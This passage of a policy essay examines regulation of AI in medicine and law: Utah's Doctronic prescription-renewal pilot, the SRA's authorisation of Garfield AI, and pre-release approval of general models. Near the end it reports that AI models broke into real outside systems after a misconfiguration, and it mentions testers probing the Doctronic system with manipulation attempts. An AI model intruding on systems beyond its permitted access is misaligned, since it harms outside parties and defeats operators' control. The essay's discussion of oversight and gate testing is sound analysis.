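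The American College of Physicians objects that the system's agreement with physicians does not by itself show that it is safe to use independently. Physicians who approve nine recommendations in ten may also start to skim, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of safety. The state could test for skimming by adding a few invented patients with dangerous drug combinations to the queue.

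In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the program's immediate suspension, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. That reason applies only to phase one, but the board was also worried about the point when physicians would no longer approve each renewal in advance.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, and there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state has since widened the experiment, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists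 pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

Changes to the system and unclear liability could both weaken the licence as the pilot continues. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. The physicians' earlier reviews would then not cover the system in use, so a large change should send it back to phase one. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. If the company can avoid paying for those injuries, it has little financial reason to check more than the state requires.

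### A law firm that cannot propose case law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors in England and Wales. In spring 2025 it authorised Garfield AI, the first firm there to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts.

The SRA checked how the firm would manage hallucinations, and the system cannot propose case law. Cheng would call this restriction Type II structure, since it makes the error difficult instead of punishing it. The restriction needs no database and raises no false alarms. It is practical because most small debt claims presumably depend more on invoices and dates than on precedent. It would not have suited Schwartz, whose argument in *Mata* needed legal authorities.

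Garfield takes no step without the client's approval, and the firm watched its early claims more closely. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, adds that a conventional rule-based program controls the language model, and that a lawyer checks any document the model helps to write. A client will probably notice a wrong invoice amount but may not notice a legal mistake, which the lawyer's check is better suited to catch.

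Garfield's co-founder, Philip Young, told Thomas that lawyers rarely change the system's work and that human review "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". The lack of changes could mean either that the documents are good or that the lawyers have stopped reading them closely.

The SRA kept sanctions in place when it authorised the firm. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration. A technology lawyer quoted by Thomas says that the regulator allows such firms only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". In May 2026 the BSB, which regulates barristers, told them to treat agentic AI as high risk (Taddia, 2026, *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*).

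### Approval before release

Utah and the SRA each assessed a system that does one kind of work, but some American legislators want the government to assess general AI models before anyone can use them. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Shavell's theory supports such a requirement most strongly where one release could cause more harm than the developer could pay for.

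The main objection is that approval is slow and depends on what regulators know. Utah spent more than seven months in phase one on a product that renews prescriptions for fewer than 200 drugs. A general model has far too many uses for a regulator to test each one that way, and the developer might have a newer version before the review ended. The regulator would also depend on the developer for much of its information, and the developer may not know how each customer will use the model. For example, a model that drafts briefs becomes riskier when a law firm gives it the password to the court's filing system.

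Catalini and colleagues think trying to slow automation is futile because firms and countries are competing. But their alternative, liability backed by insurance, is weakest for the largest harms, where approval before release makes the most sense. A regulator could reduce the delay caused by approval by approving models in stages, starting with uses in which a person still reviews the important actions.

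Approving a model cannot ensure that its users will set up their gates correctly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected test systems to the internet, and that its models had broken into real outside systems as a result. A firm can test its own gate by having the agent attempt something forbidden but harmless, such as a $1 payment to an unapproved account that the firm owns. It should repeat the test whenever the agent, its permissions or the gate changes.
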